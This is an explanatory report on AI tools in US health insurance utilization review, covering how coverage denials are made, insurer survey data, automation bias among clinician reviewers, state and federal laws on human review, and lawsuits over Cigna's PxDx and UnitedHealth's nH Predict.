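# How an AI adviser on health insurance claims should behave when a clinician must decide

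## How a coverage denial is made and where AI enters

Utilization review is a health insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. Insurers in the United States long relied on nurses, doctors and written criteria for this work. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort requests, pull facts from medical records and, in some systems, recommend a decision. A growing number of states require a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care on medical grounds, so AI may only advise on those denials. In this report, "the reviewer" means that clinician, usually a medical director on the insurer's staff, and "the assistant" means the AI system that reads the file and gives the reviewer a summary, finding or recommendation.

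A reviewer can formally meet such a requirement by rubber-stamping, which means signing a recommended denial without judging the case on its own facts. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) lists a "toothless human-in-the-loop" first among the problems with current tools. Time pressure and cost targets are major causes of rubber-stamping, and the way the assistant presents its findings may be another.

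### One request, step by step

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with private insurance breaks her hip. After surgery she moves to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists treat people who no longer need a hospital but cannot yet manage at home. Her insurer has approved fourteen days. On day eleven her doctor finds that she still cannot climb stairs or bathe without help, and asks the insurer for ten more days.

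*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, explains that utilization review has different names depending on when it happens. The insurer approved the first fourteen days before she arrived, which is prior authorization. The request for ten more comes in the middle of her care, so reviewing it is concurrent review. If the facility had kept her without asking and then sent a bill, the insurer would have done a retrospective review. A refusal before or during care can stop the treatment, while a refusal afterwards starts a dispute about who pays for it.

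Staff at the facility send in the request with her therapy notes. The insurer rarely sees the whole chart. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, insurers have no direct access to medical records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. Nor does the insurer always do the review itself. For *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage*, researchers interviewed 44 representatives of insurers, home health agencies and companies that manage care after a hospital stay, and found that many plans hand the review to outside companies. (Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65.)

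Next, in a first screen, staff or software confirm that the patient has coverage and that the file is complete, then compare the file with the insurer's clinical criteria. The insurer approves the days if the file meets the criteria and otherwise sends it to the reviewer.

An insurer can refuse coverage on administrative or clinical grounds. If the plan pays for sixty nursing-facility days a year and the patient has used them all, the refusal is administrative because it follows from the contract, regardless of her health. If she has days left but the insurer concludes that she could safely get her therapy at home, the refusal is based on medical necessity, the standard that care must meet to qualify for coverage on clinical grounds. A formal decision to deny, reduce or end coverage on those grounds is called an adverse determination. The distinction matters because, as KFF points out, state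 laws on AI in utilization review do not necessarily cover administrative refusals.

The reviewer reads the file, may call the treating doctor, and then approves the ten days, approves fewer, or denies them. After a denial, the insurer sends a letter that gives the reason and explains how to appeal. The patient can first file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds the denial, people with private coverage can ask for an external review by an organization independent of the plan, a right that the Affordable Care Act extended to all of them. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal rules. An appeal may recover the money, but it cannot restore the weeks of therapy she missed if she has gone home in the meantime.

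### Where software acts on the file

Software can act at nearly every one of these steps. The most detailed public account is in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators work together. One insurer described how its vendor, Cohere, processes a request. The system turns faxed pages into structured data and splits them into passages by meaning. It picks out clinical facts and retrieves the passages relevant to the request. Then it compares the patient with past cases that clinicians have reviewed and estimates the probability that the request meets medical necessity. If the probability is above a set threshold, the system approves the request. Otherwise, the request goes to manual review, where reviewers can use the extracted material.

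For a nursing-facility stay, a model may also predict how long the patient will need. The prediction is not itself a denial, but if the model predicts discharge on day sixteen, a request that runs to day twenty-four already looks eight days too long. Stanford Health Policy notes that such tools rarely have data on the help a patient has at home. For a woman who cannot climb stairs, that help may determine whether she is ready to leave the facility.

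Closer to the decision, an assistant can summarize the record, recommend an outcome and draft the letter. Mello and colleagues report that insurers' tools often generate both recommendations and correspondence. A letter drafted in advance deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a reviewer who opens the file and finds the denial already written can agree with one click, which is easier than disagreeing.

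### Rules, predictions and generated text

People use "AI" or "the algorithm" for systems that work quite differently and go wrong in different ways.

A fixed rule gives the same output whenever the same conditions hold. For example, a rule might approve payment if the diagnosis code is on the list for the procedure. An outsider who obtains the rule can read it and see which patients it will fail. Insurers have for years used decision trees of this sort to approve treatment. In *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) called rule-based automation a "time-tested strategy with known limitations" and proposed models that would reflect the judgment of expert panels that include patients' representatives.

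A predictive model finds patterns in past cases and produces a number, such as a probability or a length of stay. It usually gives no reasons, which makes the number hard to contest. The number also depends heavily on the cases used to train the model, and training on an insurer's past decisions treats even the bad ones as correct.

A language model reads and writes text. It typically errs by inventing details or leaving them out, and its prose reads well in both cases. The reviewer can check an invented detail against the chart, but an omission is harder to catch because the reviewer has to read the chart to know that something is missing.

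The best-known disputes concern the older kinds of system. PxDx, which Cigna used, matches procedure codes to diagnosis codes by fixed rules, and nH Predict, at issue in a suit against UnitedHealth, predicts how long a patient will need care. Evidence about these systems only partly applies to a language model that writes a summary and argues for an outcome.

### How many insurers use it, and for what

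Sixteen states sent out the NAIC questionnaire in October 2024, mainly to large insurers, with answers due the following January. Of the 93 companies that answered, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning. This often-quoted figure covers uses from marketing to fraud detection. The definition was also broad. It included ordinary statistical regression but excluded fixed scorecards.

For prior authorization, the numbers are smaller and less certain. Eighteen companies had a system in production and sixteen more expected one within a year. Published percentages based on these answers differ. The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 29%, which is eighteen of the 62 companies with any system or plan. Mello and colleagues give 37%, which matches the eighteen plus the sixteen, out of all 93 respondents. Counting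 only live systems among all respondents gives 19%. In the market for individual policies alone, however, 29 insurers reported live tools for reviewing requests for approval, which is inconsistent with the total of eighteen. The companies evidently read the questions in different ways.

Far more insurers were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for possible approval than for possible denial. Among the 76 insurers that sell individual policies, 52 reported this for approval and nine for denial. Only four of the nine had a system for denials in use. Humphreys shows the same pattern in the other markets, with 47 insurers for approval and seven for denial in the small-employer market, and 45 and five in the large-employer market. Fourteen insurers in the individual market used or planned to use AI for concurrent review, the kind that the woman with the broken hip faces.

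These answers do not show how much AI shapes denials. An insurer can truthfully say that it does not use AI to deny care and still give the reviewer an AI summary of every file that ends in a denial. One company told NAIC that its staff keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over denials and, in the same answer, that it was exploring AI models to summarize clinical notes. The survey also asked companies what share of their algorithms suggest an answer to a human who then decides, and 57 of 84 gave a figure above zero. Thirty reported that some of their algorithms run with no human intervention, and most of those 30 put the share at 5%. Both counts cover all of an insurer's operations, so they show that the advisory arrangement is common but not how often insurers use it for denials.

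Newer figures are higher but rest on weaker evidence. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a summer 2026 survey in which 97% of insurers were piloting or using AI. The survey reached only 70 executives, some of them from hospitals and other providers, and one of its publishers, Cotiviti, sells technology to insurers. In the same survey, 60% of insurers said that employees used AI tools the company had not authorized. If those employees include claim reviewers, AI may be used in reviews without auditors knowing.

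The practice is also spreading to traditional Medicare, which has required prior authorization for few services. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes WISeR, a federal pilot in six states that combines AI with human clinical review for a preselected set of services.

### Why most requests need no argument

Insurers approve most prior authorization requests. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of the nearly 53 million they received in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Newer federal data show a higher denial rate across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that these insurers denied at least one in eight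 standard requests in 2025, with rates among major insurers ranging from 2% to 25%.

Many of these cases need no clinical debate because the record plainly meets the criteria. Mello and colleagues think such cases are well suited to automation because patients wait less and reviewers have more time for difficult files. This is a good argument, but automatic approval has a side effect. Once software approves everything it can, reviewers see only the files it did not approve. They know this, and may hold it against the patient before they start reading.

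Automatic approval is also the safer place to start because of who bears the consequences of a mistake. If the insurer wrongly approves ten more days, it pays for unneeded care and passes the cost on in premiums. Unnecessary care also carries risks for the patient, but she has a bed and a therapist. If the insurer wrongly denies the days, she goes home before she can manage the stairs, pays the facility herself, or stays while the facility goes unpaid. The insurer saves money and will often never learn of the mistake, because patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to apply the highest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly signal that a request does not qualify.

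### How advice sways a reviewer, and two rates that measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it flags nothing, despite available evidence to the contrary. If the woman's chart records a fall on day ten but the assistant's summary omits it, a reviewer who has the chart open but trusts the summary and denies coverage for the days has shown automation bias. One insurer told NAIC that it monitors how long decisions take to detect this bias.

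Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. It can affect even a reviewer who reads every page. If she would otherwise have allowed ten more days, she might allow only four after being told at the start that two would be enough. Mello and colleagues fear that AI summaries give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer. In complex cases, they would not show reviewers AI summaries or recommended denials.

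The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ignoring the assistant would not achieve this if it is often right. Reliance is appropriate when *a*, the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, is near 100% and *w*, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, is near zero. Both are 100% for a reviewer who accepts every recommendation. Advice is deference-resistant if its design keeps *a* far above *w*, so that the reviewer's agreement depends on whether the advice is right.

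Insurers can more easily count the override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject. If a fraction *p* of the recommendations is right, the override rate equals 1 − [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *w*]. Quite different reviewers can therefore produce the same figure. Take 1,000 recommended denials, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong:

| Reviewer | Accepts right advice (*a*) | Accepts wrong advice (*w*) | Override rate | Wrong denials that go out | Right denials overturned |
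|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Judges each case | 98% | 20% | 9.8% | 20 | 18 |

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any insurer. The random reviewer and the careful one have almost the same override rate, but the random one sends out more than four times as many wrong denials. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and competent clinicians may disagree about that in borderline cases.

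Both rates also need separate counts for recommended approvals and recommended denials. A reviewer who catches nearly every unjustified approval but signs nearly every unjustified denial could still have a respectable average, even though almost all the errors they miss would harm patients.

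## What the law requires of the deciding clinician

State laws usually describe the clinician's part in a denial in one or two sentences, and the wording varies. Some laws bar insurers from using AI as the only basis for a denial, some require the clinician to use independent judgment, and some allow only a licensed clinician to make the decision. Texas prohibits software from making a denial even in part. For the woman with the broken hip, the wording determines whether an assistant may only summarize her therapy notes or may also recommend refusing the ten extra days and draft the denial letter.

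### Laws against AI as the "sole basis"

Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), an AI-based algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This clause is weak on its own, because an insurer that adds anything to the algorithm's output, such as a nurse's note, can argue that the algorithm was not the sole basis. A stronger section requires a physician to make every adverse determination on prior authorization, except that a clinician in the same or a similar specialty may decide if the provider who requested the care is not a physician. The law's definition of prior authorization includes an "extension of stay", so it would cover the request for ten more days.

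An assistant in Nebraska may therefore summarize the file, recommend approval or denial, and draft the letter. The summary raises a harder question than the recommendation. If the physician reads only an AI summary and then denies the days, the words "sole basis" do not settle whether AI was the sole basis for the denial. The insurer would say that the basis was the physician's judgment, but every fact behind that judgment came from AI.

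Washington's law is similar but more detailed. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) bars AI from being the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. Only a licensed clinician may deny a prior authorization request on medical necessity, and the clinician must evaluate the case by "reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law expressly allows algorithms to "process and approve" requests, but not to deny care "without human review".

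According to KFF, Illinois bars insurers from relying only on an "algorithmic automated process" and requires a clinical peer to make the adverse determination. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) explains that Iowa lets AI carry out the initial review of a request but requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make any denial.

### Laws that require independent judgment

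The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which does not mention AI, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. During that review, the director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not base the denial solely on a recommendation from any other source.

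Existing Arizona law already required a medical director to put a prior authorization denial in writing, explain it and sign it, according to *HB 2175*, a legislative summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The new duties would add nothing if a signature already implied them, so this is good evidence that Arizona lawmakers wanted more than a signature. The word "individually" also seems to rule out signing denials in batches.

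An earlier version of the bill would have banned using AI to deny care for medical reasons, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. The enacted version drops that ban, so an assistant may recommend a denial as long as the director does not rely on the recommendation alone. But its rule covers every kind of adviser, so a director who simply adopts the view of a nurse or an outside review company also breaks it.

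Utah has borrowed Arizona's wording but added an odd exception. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who makes an adverse determination either to know the patient's condition or to consult a specialist who does. A person who meets this requirement by consulting a specialist is exempt from the duty to exercise independent medical judgment, but still may not rely solely on another source's recommendation.

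### Laws that reserve the decision to a clinician

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an AI or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on medical necessity grounds and must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking". Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and that person must do so "by reviewing and considering" the same three things that Washington later listed.

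None of this stops an assistant from recommending a denial. The law sets out what information a tool must use when it "bases its determination" on a patient's case, which suggests that lawmakers expected tools to reach some kind of conclusion. The ban on delay is harder to apply. If software approves easy requests within seconds and queues the rest for manual review, a patient in the queue could argue that it delayed her care.

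The same part of the California code imposes two older duties on insurers. A denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. In concurrent review, the insurer may not end care until it has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a care plan. So in California, the woman with the broken hip could not lose her coverage on day fourteen simply because a model predicted discharge.

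The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* restricts software the least. It allows AI to "participate in decision-making processes", but AI may not issue an adverse determination until a human conducts a review "in which a clinical peer participates". A peer can take part in a review without approving its result, so this requirement is weaker than the one described in two industry summaries, RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), which say a licensed provider must review and approve the denial. AI may not "supersede the judgment" of the clinical peer, so a peer who objects should prevail, but one who has no particular opinion could apparently take part and let the denial go out.

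### Texas and the word "partly"

The Texas law went through three versions, and the changes affect how to read it. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* barred using AI as the "sole basis" of a denial. A committee then rewrote the bill, and the March 2025 version (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 815*, 2025) prohibited using an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The final text kept only a ban on using such a system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

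On a narrow reading, an assistant may still recommend a denial, because lawmakers removed a proposed ban on recommendations. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) is consistent with this reading. It describes the bill, which the association backed, as requiring a trained and qualified human to make the determination.

A broader reading relies on the word "partly", which must have some effect. If the reviewer adopts both the denial the assistant recommended and the reasons it wrote, the assistant has arguably made part of the decision. The law also has an exception that allows AI to be used for "administrative support" and fraud detection. That exception would have little purpose if AI could already do everything short of the final decision.

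The drafting history makes the narrow reading more likely, but the wording is unclear enough that a cautious insurer would not show Texas reviewers recommended denials. Sorting faxed pages is plainly administrative support, but even a summary carries some risk, because choosing which clinical facts the reviewer sees is closer to judging the case.

### Which software the laws cover

Whether a law covers a rule-based system such as Cigna's PxDx can depend on the law's definitions. A Cigna spokesperson said that the company's claims-denial process "is not powered by AI", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Nebraska's law restricts an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" without defining it, so an insurer could argue that the law doesn't cover fixed rules. Texas defines an algorithm as a computerized set of steps, which includes fixed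 rules, and California covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". Arizona's law covers recommendations from any source, so the argument would not help an insurer there.

The table gives the most natural reading of six laws. None of them mentions AI summaries or drafted letters, so "yes" means only that the law's wording does not prohibit the task.

| State | Summarize the file | Recommend approval | Recommend denial | Draft the denial letter |
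|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is not the sole basis | Yes |
| Washington | Yes | Yes, and may approve | Yes, with human review | Yes |
| Arizona | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the director also judges independently | Yes |
| California | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a clinician decides | Yes, with the responsible clinician's name and number |
| Georgia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and may issue it after the review |
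| Texas | Probably | Yes | Disputable | Disputable |

In five of the six states, then, an insurer may lawfully give the reviewer a recommended denial and a finished letter.

### The laws of 2026

State lawmakers added more to the list in 2026. RISE and Silverboard et al. give the following effective dates. Arizona's 2025 law also took effect in mid-2026, after June 30.

| State and bill | In effect from | Main rule |
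|---|---|---|
| Maryland HB 1563 | June 1, 2026 | Insurers report denials and whether they used AI |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | AI alone may not reduce a billing code |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis of a denial |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | AI must use the patient's own history and circumstances |
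| Colorado HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional must review a denial before it goes out |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer must take part in the review |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | The decision-maker must use independent judgment |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A human must review any reduction of a billing code |

The Indiana and Illinois laws concern downcoding, which means paying a claim as though the provider had delivered a less costly service. Many of the 2026 laws also impose audit or reporting duties.

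### Federal rules for Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

State insurance laws generally do not govern Medicare Advantage, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates. A 2023 CMS rule requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. It also prohibits insurers from relying on an algorithm's prediction without considering the individual patient. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) describes CMS's follow-up guidance from February 2024 as clarifying only that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

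A Medicare Advantage insurer may thus use a model that predicts discharge on day sixteen and show the prediction to its reviewer, but it may not end coverage that day because of the prediction alone if the patient still cannot climb stairs. According to RISE, CMS left additional limits on AI out of its final rule for 2026 and pointed to future rulemaking.

Medicaid's rules for managed care are older and simpler. KFF notes that they require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services, and that they don't mention AI. States can add conditions through their contracts with insurers.

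### Employer plans, where state law often stops

The largest gap in the state laws is in employer coverage. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan" (quoted by the American Action Forum). ERISA's savings clause lets states continue to regulate insurance, but the deemer clause prevents them from treating a self-insured employer plan as insurance, as the American Medical Association explains.

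Whether state law protects the injured woman depends on who pays the claims. If her employer bought a policy from an insurer, her state can regulate how that insurer reviews her request. If her employer is self-insured, meaning it pays claims from its own funds and hires an insurer to run the plan, the state's rule on clinicians probably does not protect her. She may not know which arrangement she has. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

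ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim. KFF reports that, as of May 2026, federal regulators had not explained what this means when an insurer uses AI. The Department of Labor has brought and settled one relevant case, against a company that allegedly used an automated process to deny claims in bulk. Schwarcz notes that a patient who wins under ERISA can recover the benefit but not damages for the way the insurer handled her claim.

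In 2025 many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. Because the pledge is voluntary, ERISA does not prevent insurers from honoring it in the self-insured plans they run. But the word "review" needs defining, and a patient would have difficulty enforcing the pledge.

### Whether federal AI policy will override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws of all kinds. In 2025, congressional Republicans failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That December, the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some federal funding. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that a legal challenge to the order would probably succeed, because the power to override state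 law generally belongs to Congress.

The administration then recommended, in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, that Congress set national standards that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states free to enforce general consumer protection laws. In its May 2026 brief, KFF treated whether the state rules on coverage decisions would survive as an open question. The laws in Washington and Iowa took effect on schedule over the following two months.

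If Congress adopted that approach, a state law that restricts "artificial intelligence" by name would be an obvious target. Arizona's law would have a stronger case for surviving as a general consumer protection, because it regulates how a medical director decides and applies equally to a nurse's recommendation.

### Schwarcz's objection

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, thinks most of these laws miss the main problem. He told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on a decision proposed by AI without specifying what that means. In his essay, he writes that none of the state laws specifies how much time the reviewer must spend, what materials she must examine, whether she must be free to depart from the algorithm without retaliation, or how anyone would know. He makes the same complaint about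 the Medicare Advantage rule, and thinks even the 1.2 seconds per claim that journalists reported for doctors at Cigna might technically satisfy it.

He attributes this to the nature of meaningful review rather than to careless drafting. Such review, he argues, is "a quality of cognition, not of procedure", so a legislature can regulate only outward signs of it, and each sign is unreliable. A reviewer can wait out a minimum time or open a file without reading it, and AI can write the notes meant to prove she read it.

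The objection is mostly right, but it describes the statutes too broadly. California and Washington specify what the clinician must consider, and a reviewer who looks only at a predicted length of stay has not considered the treating doctor's recommendation. In Arizona, a medical director who adopts recommended denials without forming her own view breaks the law, even if she signs each one separately.

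Nebraska's law partly addresses retaliation. It prohibits insurers from rewarding or penalizing a reviewer based on the number of denials she issues or upholds. This would bar a bonus for denials, but perhaps not a penalty for working slowly or departing too often from the predicted length of stay.

A regulator or court could enforce these provisions in an extreme case. Schwarcz thinks courts could condemn systems in which reviewers lack the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree, and could decide less clear cases individually. The statutes offer little guidance for the ordinary case, in which a reviewer spends two minutes on a plausible AI summary and then agrees with it.

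### Time, order and the medical record

The state laws quoted here set maximum times for review but no minimum. California allows up to five business days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one. For requests that arrive electronically, Washington allows three days if they are standard and one day if they are urgent. In Nebraska, a request counts as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. These limits protect patients from long waits, but they also give insurers a reason to hurry their reviewers.

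The laws also don't specify what the reviewer should see first. An insurer may show her the recommended denial before the therapy notes, and some wording even assumes this order. Arizona's director reviews "the denial", so one must exist in some form before she starts. In Minnesota, existing law brings in the physician once the review organization "has concluded" that a denial is appropriate, according to text quoted by the Minnesota Legislature. If anchoring affects reviewers, both laws involve the clinician at the point when she is most exposed to it. A Louisiana bill would have given patients a fresh look later by forbidding AI in any further review of a denial that had used it, according to a summary from the Louisiana Legislature. The state senate withdrew the bill in May 2026.

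These laws also do not clearly require the reviewer to open the medical record before a first denial. California's comes close. It requires the software to use relevant information from the patient's "medical or other clinical record", but it requires the clinician to consider the patient's clinical "history" and "circumstances". An insurer could argue that a good AI summary contains both. Nebraska requires a physician to review the pertinent records, but only on appeal, and most patients never appeal. Indiana requires a health professional to review the medical record before an insurer relies on AI to downcode a claim, according to Silverboard and colleagues. That duty protects the provider's payment, and none of the other laws quoted here protects a patient as explicitly when an insurer is about to refuse care.

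## What court records show about human review

Most state laws require a clinician to decide but give little detail about what deciding involves. Lawsuits show more about how insurers have organized the work, because a court can make a company describe its process and hand over internal documents. The two main cases, against Cigna and UnitedHealth, have not reached trial, so most of the public record still comes from the two sides' lawyers.

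When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The judge does not decide the merits at that stage, as Courthouse News pointed out about the Cigna ruling. Such a ruling helps show what the law forbids, but it is not evidence of what the company did. Among the companies' own court filings, a sworn declaration carries more weight than a lawyer's brief, and the two do not always match.

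### How PxDx turns a mismatch into a denial

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is a proposed class action that patients filed in California in July 2023, four months after the news organization ProPublica reported on Cigna's review of claims. A doctor's office bills for a service under a procedure code and gives the patient's condition as a diagnosis code. PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether these codes fit Cigna's coverage policies, which list the conditions that justify a given test or treatment. The review is retrospective because the patient has already received the service.

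In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which each side set out its case, Cigna described the next step. If a claim lacks a qualifying diagnosis code or fails another criterion in the policy, it goes to a medical director for "review and sign-off". The director considers the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approves the denial if she agrees with it. Cigna says the process also speeds up payment for covered services.

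The plaintiffs call the same step rubber-stamping, alleging that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that Cigna promised a medical director would decide, but that its directors "are not involved in reviewing patients' claims".

These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Cigna's list of what a director considers does not include the medical record. The director has the codes and the policy, roughly what the software had, so she can do little more than confirm the mismatch. A mismatch may mean that the test was unnecessary, or only that someone in the doctor's office chose a vague code. The record could show which. Cigna adds that its directors overturn denials on appeal when they receive information that establishes medical necessity, so the evidence about the patient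 may reach a director only if someone appeals the denial.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The label matters little to the California claim, which depends on whether a licensed professional made the denial.

### One hundred hours for 300,000 denials

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. That comes to about 100 hours of review for all the doctors together. ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at that average.

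The table shows what slower review would have required, assuming a full-time doctor works about 347 hours in two months and spends all of them on review.

| Average time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 72 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | 144 |

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, will show this. It did not offer another figure in the joint report. Review times may also have varied from claim to claim. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a batch of 500 claims and then signs them all averages 1.2 seconds per claim, even if she looked closely at a dozen and ignored the rest. But 100 hours is not enough to give 300,000 claims individual attention, however the time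 is divided. Even if the true average were fifty times higher, a doctor would have one minute per claim, which is enough to compare two codes with a policy but not to read a chart.

Cigna's better argument is that time is the wrong measure, because PxDx makes review efficient by letting directors rely on policies drawn from published medical evidence. This is plausible for some claims. If no diagnosis on the claim could justify the test, a doctor can see that quickly, but her review adds nothing to the rule. When the codes don't decide the claim, she needs the record and time to read it.

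### The "pushes the button" ruling

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that doctors make the decisions because they use PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 31, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that their plans promised a medical director would determine medical necessity. Drozd held that Cigna could not treat this promise as kept "so long as a medical director pushes the button" while an algorithm decides. He reached this result even while assuming he should defer to Cigna's reading of the plan unless it conflicted with the plan's plain language.

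Drozd, a federal judge, thought that 1.2 seconds per request would not satisfy California's statute. He wrote that, if the allegations are true, the algorithm denied the requests, and doctors who spend so little time on each one cannot even oversee it. Schwarcz suspects that 1.2 seconds might technically satisfy the Medicare Advantage rule on physician review.

But Drozd dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because no plaintiff had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the service. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, also lost their claims about PxDx itself. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The three had no evidence to the contrary.

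Half of the people who sued over PxDx could not show that Cigna had used it on their claims. According to the complaint, another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned of its use from the ProPublica article years later. Patients who never sue are even less likely to find out how an insurer reviewed their claims.

Two plaintiffs remained by August 24, 2026, when both sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were testifying for both this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a parallel case in Connecticut. The parties proposed October 29, 2026, as the date for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Written arguments on that request would continue into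 March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

### How nH Predict enters a nursing-facility stay

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns patients much like the woman with the broken hip, except that they had Medicare Advantage plans. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, according to Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that UnitedHealth used naviHealth's nH Predict tool in place of physicians to end coverage. naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays, began this work for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020.

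The fullest account of the company's side is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief of February 4 with sworn declarations by naviHealth managers. nH Predict uses past stays in skilled nursing facilities to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how intensive her therapy will be, how much help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to the hospital. It also reports where similar patients went when they left.

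About 2,000 nurses and therapists handle the cases first. About 460 of them review prior authorization requests, and 1,500 "care coordinators" follow patients already in a facility. Both groups may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot determine that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The director then reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria. New directors train for eight to twelve weeks. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to deny care.

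Coordinators use the tool to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment before she leaves. They also use it to help set the dates for checking whether the stay is still medically necessary. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a director. UnitedHealth stresses that the coordinator has the final say over the schedule and that federal payment rules require periodic assessments anyway.

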